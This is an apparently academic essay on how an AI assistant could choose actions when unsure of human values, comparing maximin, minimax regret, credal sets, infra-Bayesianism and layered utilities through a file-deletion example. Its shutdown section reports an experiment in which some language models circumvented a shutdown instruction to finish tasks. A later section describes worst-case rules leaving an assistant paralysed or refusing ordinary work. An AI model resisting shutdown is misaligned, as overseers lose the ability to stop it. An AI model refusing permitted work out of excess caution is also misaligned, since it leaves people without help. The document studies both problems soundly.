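If two utility functions predict the same observations, every observation multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio the designer set at the start. This is the best argument for dropping the probabilities, because otherwise a ratio that no evidence can correct may decide whether the AI deletes the files. A Bayesian can reply that the designer may have good reasons for the starting ratio. Few people would value a recoverable deletion at 68, and a designer who knows this should use it to set the ratio.

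### Maximin and minimax regret

An action is dominated if another does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that almost everyone agrees that one should not choose a dominated action, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the undominated actions. None of the three actions in the file example is dominated.

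Maximin chooses the action whose worst outcome is best:

max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>θ</sub> U<sub>θ</sub>(a)

Minimax regret first calculates how far each action falls short of the best available action under each hypothesis. It then chooses the action whose largest shortfall is smallest:

min<sub>a</sub> max<sub>θ</sub> [max<sub>b</sub> U<sub>θ</sub>(b) − U<sub>θ</sub>(a)]

| Action | Worst utility | Regret under θ1 | Regret under θ2 | Regret under θ3 | Largest regret |
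|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −60 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 60 |
| Archive | −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

A maximin assistant leaves the files alone. It would do so even if archiving lowered utility by only a hundredth of a unit under θ3, because it ignores the gains of 6 and 8 under the other hypotheses. An assistant that minimises its largest regret archives the files, because leaving them could mean missing out on 10 units of utility. It would leave them only if archiving lowered utility by more than 10 units under θ3.

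The regret rule also guarantees that archiving is at most 4 units worse than the best action, whatever the person wants. The same limit holds for expected utility under any probabilities, because an average of shortfalls can't exceed the largest one. Two engineers who disagree about whether θ3 has a probability of 1 or 5 per cent can therefore both accept this limit.

Both rules still compare utilities across hypotheses. Minimax regret needs a common unit, as expected utility does, and maximin needs a common zero as well. Adding 5 to every entry in the θ3 column leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but the worst utilities become −55 for deleting, 3 for archiving and 0 for leaving, so a maximin assistant now archives. Regrets don't change, because they depend only on differences within a column. However, multiplying the θ1 column by twenty raises the largest regret to 80 for archiving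 and 200 for leaving, while for deleting it stays at 60, so a minimax-regret assistant then deletes the files.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) explains that a worst-case rule typically makes the same choice as a Bayesian with a particular prior, called the least favourable one. A critic might therefore object that both rules contain a prior. For the maximin assistant, that prior is certainty that θ3 is true. For minimax regret, the calculation has to allow random choices, and the assistant then archives with a probability of 30 in 31 and deletes otherwise, which lowers its largest expected regret slightly, to about 3.9. The matching prior gives θ1 about 93.5 per cent and θ3 about 6.5 per cent. Lim and Park point out that such a prior need not represent anyone's beliefs, since it depends on the rule and on which options are available.

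### Regan and Boutilier's elicitation method

Minimax regret can also show which questions are worth asking. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies it to problems in which an agent knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, but knows only upper and lower limits on the reward for each action in each state.

Their program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret and the reward function under which that policy does worst compared with the best alternative. A person then answers whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state is at least b, the midpoint of its current limits. Either answer halves the interval. The question can be posed as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, so people don't have to put numbers on their wishes.

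The simplest strategy is to ask about the widest interval. It is better to also consider how often the current policy, or the alternative that beats it, would take that action, because a reward that neither policy collects can't affect the regret.

Regan and Boutilier tested both strategies on 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten states, five actions and so 50 unknown rewards. With the better strategy, the program found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove that it had an optimal policy after fewer than 100. By the end, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Asking about the widest interval reduced this to 15.6 per cent, but the regret fell more slowly because the program learned less about the rewards that mattered.

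In the next experiment, a system divided computing resources between two servers. There were 900 rewards to learn, and each answer would require a server to run simulations that take a lot of computation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the rewards. A program that used maximin policies to choose its questions asked about 68 per cent of the rewards and ended up with worse policies.

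The file example shows how an assistant can ignore most of what it doesn't know. Suppose the loss from deleting the records under θ3 could be anything from 6 to 600. Archiving has a largest regret of 4 whatever the loss is, and deletion has a largest regret of at least 6, so the assistant doesn't need to ask how bad the loss would be, though it might need to if it maximised expected utility.

The simulated answers in these experiments were always correct, and Regan and Boutilier left the handling of mistaken answers to future work. A single wrong answer would permanently remove the true reward function from the set, as in the sandwich example from Adam and Destercke's work on possibility theory.

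A low regret also applies only to the options the program considered. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) aims to learn stakeholders' values in a form that policymakers can reuse when the available policies change. It points out that a limit on regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas a good approximation of the utilities does. If our assistant gained an action worth 20 under θ1, archiving could fall 14 units short instead of 4. The paper also notes that regret can provide the more durable guarantee if the program calculates it over all possible directions of improvement, not just the current policies. That calculation means learning the utilities themselves, including the parts that Regan and Boutilier's program ignored to save time.

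### Regret in training language models

Regret can also help with the problem that Gao and colleagues studied, in which optimising too hard against a reward model makes a language model's answers worse. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) allow the reward model's scores for each prompt to be wrong by a limited total amount, which gives a set of plausible reward functions. They compare training for the highest worst-case reward with training for the smallest worst-case regret.

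Suppose the reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, and the errors could add up to 2 points. A model that maximises its worst-case reward gives each answer half the time, so it ignores the ranking. A model that minimises its worst-case regret gives the higher-scored answer 75 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues proved that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret rule earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case reward rule, even if the scores are inaccurate. The theorem does not guarantee this if the ranking is wrong.

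In their experiment, they trained a language model with half a billion parameters and measured its improvement with a separate reward model that played no part in training. Each figure is the highest point that a method reached, averaged over five runs:

| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard method that trusts the reward model | 1.27 |
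| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both regret versions clearly beat worst-case reward, but only the full version beat ordinary training. It also allowed for larger errors as the model moved away from its original behaviour, which probably explains part of its advantage. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the results, and a developer would need something similar to know when to stop training. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the choice between the two worst-case rules matters in practice.

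### Options that nobody chooses

The standard objection to minimax regret is that its choice between two actions can depend on a third action that the agent rejects. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019) gives an example with four stocks and three economic scenarios. One stock has a largest regret of 26 and another has 27, so the investor buys the first. Then a fifth stock, which pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the others, becomes available. The investor doesn't buy it, but it raises the first stock's largest regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27, so the investor switches to the second.

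The same thing can happen to the files. Suppose the assistant could also duplicate all the records on the same disk, which would be worth 9 under θ3 and −20 under θ1 and θ2. Or suppose it could wipe the whole disk, which would be worth 100 under θ1 and −500 under θ2 and θ3. The largest regrets are then:

| Available actions | Delete | Archive | Leave | New action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
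| Original three | 60 | 4 | 10 | none | archive |
| With duplicating | 69 | 11 | 10 | 30 | leave |
| With wiping the disk | 90 | 94 | 100 | 508 | delete |

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that this is a general weakness. Any option that is best in one scenario can become the regret rule's choice if someone adds another option with suitable outcomes, so people can manipulate the rule by adding options they never expect anyone to take. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because a new option never changes how it ranks the old ones. In both cases above, it would still favour leaving the files alone. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that for this reason a single ranking can represent maximin-style preferences, while regret minimisation needs a separate record of what the agent would choose from each list of options.

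The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection. Manski replies that it matters only if it leads to bad decisions, and that the reversals never force the agent to choose a dominated action. The reversals are also limited, because minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition, discussed in *Maximin Safety* (2015), under which adding an action that is never strictly best under any hypothesis makes no difference. So a shop can't influence a customer who minimises regret by adding a decoy, a product that is worse in every way than another on the shelf.

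This reply works better for duplicating the records than for wiping the disk. If the assistant can duplicate the records, more is at stake under θ3 than it had assumed, which might be a reason for more caution. But the option of wiping the disk, which the assistant rejects, seems to be no reason to delete records that the person may need. This problem is worse for an assistant that thinks up its own options, because its decision could depend on how many extreme plans it happened to consider. A designer could measure regret against a fixed list of reasonable actions, but would then have to decide what belongs on the list.

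### When only the best and worst cases count

Hurwicz proposed an alternative to maximin and minimax regret that also doesn't need probabilities. It scores each action by a weighted average of its worst and best utilities, with a weight α on the worst. In the file example, the assistant deletes the files if α is below one thirtieth, leaves them alone if α is above 0.8, and archives them in between.

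Hurwicz and Arrow also showed that their axioms for complete ignorance make something like this hard to avoid. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a short version of the proof. Take an action worth 0, 0 and 10 under three hypotheses and another worth 10, 10 and 0. Each action has the same value under the first two hypotheses, so merging those two shouldn't affect how the actions compare. The actions are then worth (0, 10) and (10, 0), which differ only in how the hypotheses are labelled, so they must be equally good. The second action is also as good as one worth 0, 10 and 10, because again only the labels differ. The first action is therefore as good as one worth 0, 10 and 10, so the middle value makes no difference. An agent that satisfies these conditions can look only at the best and worst cases.

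Denœux regards the theorem as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule, but it can equally count against the conditions. They make an action worth 0, 10 and 10 only as good as one worth 0, 0 and 10, even though the first is better under one hypothesis and never worse. Minimax regret avoids the conclusion because its ranking of two actions can depend on which other options are available. One can also reject the theorem's assumption that the agent is completely ignorant. The engineers who put the probability of θ3 between 1 and 5 per cent know much more than that.

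### Credal sets

A credal set of all the probability distributions these engineers consider admissible can represent what they know. Theorists usually assume that such a set includes all averages of its members. The lower expectation of an action is its smallest expected utility under any distribution in the set. The rule of choosing the action with the highest lower expectation is known as maxmin expected utility. Suppose θ2 has a probability of 25 per cent, θ3 has between 1 and 5 per cent, and θ1 has the rest:

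| Action | Expected utility with θ3 at 1% | Expected utility with θ3 at 5% | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 7.8 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Archive | 6.42 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assistant archives the files. Under pure maximin it left them alone, because that rule allows for θ3 being certain. Maxmin expected utility reduces to maximin if the set contains every distribution, and to ordinary expected utility if it contains only one. Manski also describes a regret version, which minimises the largest expected regret over the set.

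Credal sets also fit the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn, which neither a single probability distribution nor the pessimistic possibilistic criterion could fit. The probability of red is exactly one third, but the probability of green could be anything from zero to two thirds, so a bet on red has a better worst case than a bet on green. A bet on "green or blue" also has a better worst case than a bet on "red or blue", because its probability of winning is exactly two thirds, while the other's could be as low as one third.

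The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that they weakened the independence axiom so that it applies only to mixtures with a constant act, one that has the same result in every state. Other mixtures can reduce uncertainty. With the urn, either a bet on green or a bet on blue might have no chance of winning. But someone who tosses a fair coin to choose between them has a one-third chance of winning, whatever the mix of green and blue. An agent that is indifferent between the two bets may reasonably prefer the coin toss to either one, but the full independence axiom forbids this preference.

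Critics ask why an engineer who can't defend one exact number should be able to defend two. In the example, only the upper limit affects the decision. The assistant deletes the files if the upper limit for θ3 is below about 3.2 per cent and archives them if it is above. This is the same threshold as for a single probability, so the engineers still have to decide whether the upper limit is above or below it. The difference is that when two estimates disagree, the rule always acts on the more worrying one.

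### Infra-Bayesianism

The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 as a theory of learning and decision-making for agents that can't describe their world exactly. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) motivate the theory in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* by explaining that the strongest guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of their hypotheses is true. But an agent in the real world can't have a complete model of its surroundings, because they include the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

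The theory replaces probability distributions with affine measures, or a-measures, written (λμ, b). In the simple version that Aryal and colleagues use, μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. If a function f gives the value of each history, the a-measure evaluates it as:

λ · E<sub>μ</sub>[f] + b

An infradistribution Ψ is a set of a-measures, and its lower expectation is the lowest of their evaluations:

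E<sub>Ψ</sub>[f] = inf<sub>(λμ, b) in Ψ</sub> (λ · E<sub>μ</sub>[f] + b)

The agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If λ is 1 and b is 0 for every member, this is the rule for credal sets. If the set also has only one member, it is ordinary expected utility maximization.

The scale λ and offset b keep track of possibilities that observations have ruled out. Suppose the assistant thought the person was equally likely to ask for help or to tidy up alone, and that tidying up alone would have been worth 6. When the person asks for help, λ becomes one half, the probability of the histories that are still possible, and b becomes 3, which is half of 6. The assistant keeps the 3, even though nothing can change it now, because worst-case rules that ignore such values can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. The offset helps to prevent this.

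Infra-Bayesianism lets a designer combine hypotheses with or without weights. Suppose one engineer assigns probabilities of 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01, and the other assigns 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A classical mixture gives each engineer a weight and averages their evaluations. With equal weights, deleting is worth 6.4 and archiving 6.26, so the assistant deletes the files. A Knightian mixture is the union of the two sets, without weights, and the assistant values each action at the lower of its two evaluations. Deleting is worth 5.0 and archiving 6.1, so the assistant archives the files.

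A designer can nest the two kinds of mixture. If a company has good statistics on how often people mean θ1 or θ2 but none on θ3, it could average over θ1 and θ2 and then form a union with θ3. If θ1 is three times as likely as θ2, archiving is worth 6.5 on average if θ3 is false and −2 if it is true. The assistant would judge archiving by the −2 and leave the files alone, so its caution depends on where the designer leaves out the weights. Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent that supports such combinations, but only for simple problems in which each decision stands alone.

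### The utility function as part of the environment

In these definitions, the agent is uncertain about the world but knows the function f that evaluates each history. An assistant that doesn't know what people want is uncertain about f itself. On an online forum, someone learning the theory asked whether it could apply to value learning, and suggested treating the assisted person's unknown utility function as part of the environment. Each history would then include the true θ, and f would evaluate it according to U<sub>θ</sub>. The worst case would cover everything the person might still want as well as everything that might happen. The calculations with the two engineers already work this way.

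Another participant valued the theory for showing how much is possible when none of an agent's hypotheses is true, but doubted that it was a good practical guide. The utility function that leads an agent to behave well depends on how the agent makes decisions. If it reasons about worst cases, the utilities that produce good behaviour may look strange to people. This would hinder any approach in which people examine and correct what an AI has learned about their values.

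The file example shows how this could happen. A maximin assistant leaves the files alone, but adding 5 to every entry in the θ3 column makes it archive them. Someone who checked the new column would wonder why leaving the files untouched has a utility of 5 when it changes nothing. Resetting that entry to 0 and subtracting 5 from the others in the column would restore the old behaviour.

The first participant replied that a successful value learner should match people's preferences, including their preferences over gambles. Its utilities would then differ from theirs only in the choice of zero and unit, and ought to make sense to them. This is true of each hypothesis separately, but the two versions of the θ3 column differ only in their zero and still lead to different decisions. A designer could have the agent minimise worst-case regret instead, since regrets don't depend on the zero. The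 decision would then depend on which other actions were available.

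## The case that values are incomplete or ranked in layers

One person can have several utility functions at once. A designer who keeps a set of utility functions usually assumes instead that only one of them describes the person and that the assistant doesn't know which. Suppose the owner of the old files also has ten years of photographs, and cares about both disk space and memories. Compared with leaving the photographs alone, deleting them is worth 6 for space and −5 for memories. If the owner has never decided how much space matters relative to memories, they may not prefer either option. The assistant would then have no preference to discover, even if it knew both numbers exactly.

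Wang illustrates this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would probably have remained hard even if he had known exactly how much he could contribute and how much she would suffer, because he struggled to weigh two very different things against each other.

People may also rank one consideration above any amount of another. Someone might refuse to give up their tax records for any amount of disk space. If each extra gigabyte adds the same value and the records have a finite value, an ordinary utility function implies that enough gigabytes would outweigh them.

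### The assistance game as a signalling game

Benavoli and colleagues argue that a safe AI system needs to represent both kinds of preference, as well as its own uncertainty. They recast the assistance game as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another player:

1. Chance determines the human's utility function and the random errors the human will make.
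2. The human sends a message, which is a record of their choices between options.
3. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the utility function. It then has the same choices as in the off-switch game: carry out a new action, keep the status quo, or defer to the human, who can allow the action or refuse it.

The original off-switch game gave the robot a belief about the human's utilities. Here the robot has to form that belief from the human's choices. The main results still hold with a single utility function, including the result that the robot defers to an error-prone human only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities. If deferring also carries a small penalty, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a rational human.

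Benavoli and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random utility functions, giving the robot 30 error-prone comparisons each time. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred, while robots that approximated the full probability distribution sometimes did, even when the approximation was crude.

### When people have to choose

Developers who ask people which of two answers is better usually don't let them reply that neither is. Benavoli and colleagues worked out how this affects someone with two utility functions. They assume that a person who has to choose puts a weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second, and that w varies at random from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is then approximately:

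P(x over y) ≈ Φ((tΔ<sub>1</sub> + (1 − t)Δ<sub>2</sub>) / (τ · |Δ<sub>1</sub> − Δ<sub>2</sub>|))

Here Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> are the advantages of x over y on the two utilities, and t and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the weight. Φ is the normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero.

For the photographs, Δ<sub>1</sub> is 6 and Δ<sub>2</sub> is −5. If the weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person chooses deletion about 68 per cent of the time. If deletion were better on both counts, they would always choose it. The person never makes a mistake, but their choices look inconsistent under an assistant's assumption that they have a single utility function.

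The assistant can also misjudge how much is at stake. If deletion were worth 600 for space and −500 for memories, the person would still choose it 68 per cent of the time, because the same weights decide the choice. But if the assistant assumes that people make random errors of a fixed size, it will infer from the 68 per cent split that the options are almost equally good, and so treat a very important choice as trivial.

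Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods are flawed from the start, because forced choices make a rational person look error-prone and a robot that is certain never defers to an error-prone person. However, a robot that stays uncertain may still defer, so the argument doesn't show that every safe system has to represent incomplete preferences. The argument also relies on the person's weights varying between choices. Someone who always happened to use the same weight would look consistent, and the robot would learn a preference that the person doesn't have.

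### Learning several utilities at once

One proposal is to let people answer that neither option is better, and to have the robot learn a vector of utilities, with one entry for each thing the person cares about. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one. In a simulation with two hidden utilities, a program recovered the shape of both from 100 choices of this kind.

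The program did this with ordinary Bayesian learning, using a probability distribution over possible pairs of utility functions. Critics of the assistance game have suggested that AI systems should use sets of probabilities instead. Benavoli and colleagues reply that the critics confuse how a system learns with what it learns about, since a system with exact probabilities can learn that a person's preferences are incomplete. Their paper therefore supports richer utilities more than it supports abandoning probability.

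They also state that allowing incomplete preferences restores the robot's reason to defer, and that no other action beats deferring if the human is rational and the robot is uncertain. But this doesn't follow from their assumptions, which include that the human keeps the status quo unless the new action is better in the vector sense. Suppose the robot has a plan for the photographs that is equally likely to be worth 10 for space and −1 for memories, or −1 for space and 10 for memories. The human would refuse it in either case, so deferring is worth 0 on both counts. Acting without asking is worth 4.5 on average on each count, so it beats deferring.

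The original argument works because a human with one utility function always picks the option that is worth more. With two utility functions, a human who refuses may give up a large gain on one to avoid a small loss on the other.

### Ruth Chang on hard choices

A vector of utilities leaves open what to do when neither option beats the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that the answer depends on why neither is better. If the options can't be compared at all, nothing about them rules out flipping a coin. But Chang thinks that in many hard choices, such as whether to become a physician or an architect, the options are "on a par". They are comparable and similar in overall value but not equal, and each is better in different respects. She holds that the way such options compare never justifies a coin flip, and that a machine should recognise the choice as hard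 and bring in a human.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang says that ethics, law and economics wrongly assume that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another, as if values were ordered like lengths or weights. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a publicly funded project led by Chang to build parity into the design of AI systems.

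The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI summarises Chang's view of how people resolve hard choices. They can "drift" into an option or commit to it, and committing makes the option more valuable to them. For example, someone choosing a partner can make one person the best choice by committing to them. If this is right, the preference doesn't exist until the person commits, so an assistant couldn't have learned it from any amount of earlier data.

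Wang agrees that people can form a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts. But Wang complains that Chang doesn't say which AI technologies the argument applies to, or explain what goes wrong when a machine fails to recognise a hard choice. Wang also thinks picking arbitrarily is fine when little is at stake, as in choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. An assistant that interrupted its user over every such choice would be annoying.

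Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise more basic assumptions, which they call the "preferentist" approach: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying preferences, and that alignment means matching an AI system to the preferences of one or more people. A vector of utilities does not require people to be able to rank everything, but it still describes them by what they prefer. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and leave it unresolved.

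### Eckersley's argument from impossibility theorems

Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a utility function in the strict sense. The argument starts from population ethics, where philosophers compare populations of different sizes. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that several plausible conditions on these comparisons contradict each other. One version involves four populations:

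| Population | Description | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | Very happy people | At least as good as D, because no number of barely good lives outweighs great happiness |
| B | The people in A, slightly happier, plus many people with barely good lives | At least as good as A, because it only adds good lives and happiness |
| C | As many people as B, all with equal and barely good lives | At least as good as B, because it is equal |
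| D | As many people as C, all slightly happier but with lives that are still barely good | Better than C, because everyone is happier |

Together, the conditions make D better than C, C at least as good as B, B at least as good as A, and A at least as good as D. No complete ranking can satisfy all four. Eckersley points out that learning the ranking from people won't help, because people's comparisons of pairs of outcomes will contain the same conflict.

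Eckersley suggests two ways to avoid the contradiction. The first is a partial order, which leaves some comparisons open. At least two must stay open, because any three settle the fourth. The second is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1. This means one of the conditions must have at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. With n conditions in the cycle, one must have at least a 1/n chance.

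One can accept the theorem and still believe in a complete ranking by giving up one of the theorem's conditions. Some philosophers, for instance, accept that enough barely good lives are better than a smaller, very happy population. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree about it. This is a good reason for the machine to remain uncertain, but it doesn't show that human values are incomplete. The second proposal even allows that one complete ranking may be correct, though nobody knows which.

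### Too many permissible actions

Incomplete preferences may permit too much. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Only the second option includes cake, so neither is better in every respect, and a rule that rejects an option only when another is better in every respect permits both. The same rule permits an assistant to delete the photographs without asking, because neither deleting nor keeping them is better on both counts.

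Sequences of choices can make this worse. Suppose the person can't compare storing their photographs on an external drive with storing them in a cloud account, even if the account includes a free backup. An assistant could move the photographs from the account with the backup to the drive, and later to an account without a backup. Its rule permits each move, but the person ends up with a clearly worse option than the one they started with. The assistant can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any option that is worse than one of them.

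A designer can also limit the weights. Suppose the person would put between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight on space and the rest on memories. Deleting the photographs then scores between −0.6 and 1.6, so the comparison remains undecided. Deleting a folder of blurred duplicates, worth 6 for space and −1 for memories, scores between 1.8 and 3.2, so the assistant can safely go ahead. Preventing the Holocaust would beat the cake under any sensible weights. Limiting the weights requires a common unit for space and memories, much as averaging requires one across value hypotheses.

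Eckersley lists several responses to the comparisons that remain open, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, but admits that none is ideal and that a partial order can leave a system unable to act. Probabilities over rankings are more flexible. A system could, for example, take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a certain margin, and otherwise ask for help.

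### An instruction that outranks every task

Benavoli and colleagues use layered values to address the shutdown problem, which is how to design a useful machine that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some language models circumvented a shutdown instruction to finish a series of tasks.

Suppose a robot's utility is the sum of a value for shutting down and a value for its task. To make the robot always obey "shut down", the first value has to exceed anything the robot could gain by continuing. But then the robot will also shut itself down when the person wants it to continue. The designer therefore has to assign the first value to obeying the person's order, whatever it is, rather than to shutting down.

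The bonus for obeying must also exceed the total the robot could gain by disobeying. If the bonus is 100 and disobeying gains up to 30 per task, the robot obeys when it has three tasks left but may disobey when it has four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which the robot may disobey. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 20, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one.

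Lexicographic utilities solve this by keeping the two values separate. The robot first compares actions by whether they obey the instruction, and compares their task values only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before considering the second. No number of completed tasks can therefore justify disobeying. Theorists call these utilities non-Archimedean because they lack the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount.

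If the designer knows the maximum number of tasks and how much each could gain, a large finite bonus gives the same behaviour as lexicographic utilities. Lexicographic utilities are more useful when there is no such limit.

Such a priority is hard to learn from people's choices. If the data don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the robot learns to prefer whichever outcome people chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the top layer and learning only the value of the tasks, though they leave open how to implement the priority. This approach may be sensible, but the priority then comes from the designer and not from evidence about what the person wants.

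### Maximin from expected utility

Infinitely large differences in value can also turn expected utility into something close to maximin. In *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, Daniel Lehmann allows utilities that contain infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Lehmann still multiplies utilities by ordinary probabilities and adds the results, but treats two totals as equal if their difference is infinitesimal relative to their size.

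Let ε be an infinitesimal. In the file example, losing needed records could have a utility of −1, having to move them back −ε, and a cluttered disk −ε². If deletion has a 1 per cent chance of losing needed records, its expected utility is −0.01 plus infinitesimal terms. Archiving can't lose them, so its expected utility is infinitesimal, and the assistant archives. It would do so even if the chance were one in a billion. If every action could lose the records, it would choose the one least likely to do so. The rule therefore compares worst outcomes first, as maximin does, but uses probabilities to break ties.

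Lehmann's rule differs from a lexicographic rule. Suppose two ways of deleting the files both have a 1 per cent chance of losing needed records, but one leaves the disk tidier. A lexicographic rule ranks the tidier option higher, while Lehmann's rule ranks the two equally, because the difference between them is infinitesimal compared with 0.01. Lehmann explains that lexicographic rules satisfy the independence axiom and maximin doesn't, so no lexicographic rule can reproduce maximin.

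The result reduces the disagreement between the two camps. Armstrong argued that a designer with a reason to use a worst-case rule can include that reason in the utilities, and Lehmann shows how to do this exactly for one form of maximin. The remaining disagreement is about whether any outcome is infinitely worse than another, and whether a sufficiently small difference should count at all.

The construction also has some of maximin's weaknesses. Adding 2 to every utility gives 1, 2 − ε and 2 − ε², and the rule can no longer distinguish the last two, so its choices depend on where the designer sets zero. Lehmann's main theorem, which states the axioms behind the rule, covers only positive utilities, but the maximin example uses negative ones.

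### When a trivial gain comes first

Under strict priority, any gain on the top layer, however small, outweighs everything below it. Suppose the top layer is the probability of keeping needed records safe. One way of archiving the files has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them and takes a week, while another has a two-in-a-billion chance and takes a minute. The assistant must choose the slower method. Since two actions rarely have exactly the same risk, the lower layers would hardly ever affect a decision. Lehmann's rule has the same problem, because a difference of one in a billion is tiny but not infinitesimal.

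Benavoli and colleagues raise a similar objection themselves. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot with "do not kill" on its top layer might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They reply that shutdown instructions are easier to handle because their meaning is fairly clear and designers can prepare for the consequences. When a pilot switches off an aircraft's autopilot, for example, the pilot takes over. They think strict priority is much harder to apply to vaguer rules, though not impossible with similar safeguards.

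This reply works in their model, where the robot directly chooses whether to shut down, but a real robot might also be able to affect how reliably its off switch works. If more maintenance could raise the switch's reliability from 99.99 to 99.991 per cent, strict priority would require the robot to do that maintenance before any useful work. A designer could prevent this by counting anything above 99.9 per cent as full compliance. But then the robot could accept a risk of just under 0.1 per cent on every task. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63 per cent.

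## What worst-case reasoning costs, and whether it still asks for help

Rules that judge actions by their worst case can make an assistant safe but useless, much like a robot that spends all its time making its off switch slightly more reliable. An assistant using maximin would archive the old files if it considered only θ1 and θ2, but adding θ3 makes it leave them alone, however far-fetched θ3 may be.

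### One hypothesis against every action

In the extreme case, pessimism rules out every option. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must pick an acceptable answer from several written by a language model. The learner keeps every reward function that fits its training data, and each function labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable. A pessimistic learner accepts an answer only if all the functions it has kept label it acceptable.

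In one of their examples, every prompt has two possible answers. The first is acceptable and the second may not be, except on one unknown prompt, where the reverse is true. Until the learner finds that prompt, any new prompt could be it. Some of the remaining functions then accept only the first answer and others accept only the second, so the pessimistic learner rejects both, even though at least one is acceptable.

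Pessimism still works in this model if all the reward functions agree on the order in which answers become unacceptable, because the learner can pick the answer that would be the last to become unacceptable. For the general case, Hanneke and colleagues train a program to tell the acceptable answer from the unacceptable one in a pair. The program then runs a tournament, comparing every pair of candidates and choosing the answer with the most wins. If every comparison between an acceptable and an unacceptable answer is correct, the winner must be acceptable.

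The tournament avoids paralysis because it only has to be right on most prompts. In the example, always preferring the first answer is wrong on at most one prompt. However, the tournament doesn't protect a designer who fears a disaster on exactly that prompt.

Other rules limit the veto in different ways. Suppose the assistant considers another hypothesis, θ4, under which the person needs the records to stay where they are because a court has forbidden moving them. Deleting the files is then worth −1,000, archiving them −500 and leaving them 0.

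| Rule | When the assistant leaves the files alone |
|---|---|
| Maximin | always, because θ3 is enough |
| Minimax regret | if archiving loses more than 10 under θ4 |
| Pessimistic possibilistic utility | if θ4 has a plausibility of at least 3 |
| Expected utility | if θ4 has a probability above about 1.2 per cent |

The last two rows start from the earlier plausibilities of 4, 3 and 2 and probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Minimax regret depends on the size of a loss but not its likelihood, so a hypothesis that nobody believes can still stop the assistant if it implies a terrible loss. The possibilistic criterion can discount such a hypothesis but treats all losses at the bottom of the scale alike.

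Expected utility accounts for both the likelihood and the size of an outcome, but it can also lead to paralysis. If archiving were worth −500 million under θ4, giving θ4 a probability of one in 82 million would be enough to stop the assistant. A designer who uses expected utility therefore has to limit either how bad an outcome can be or which hypotheses get a probability at all.

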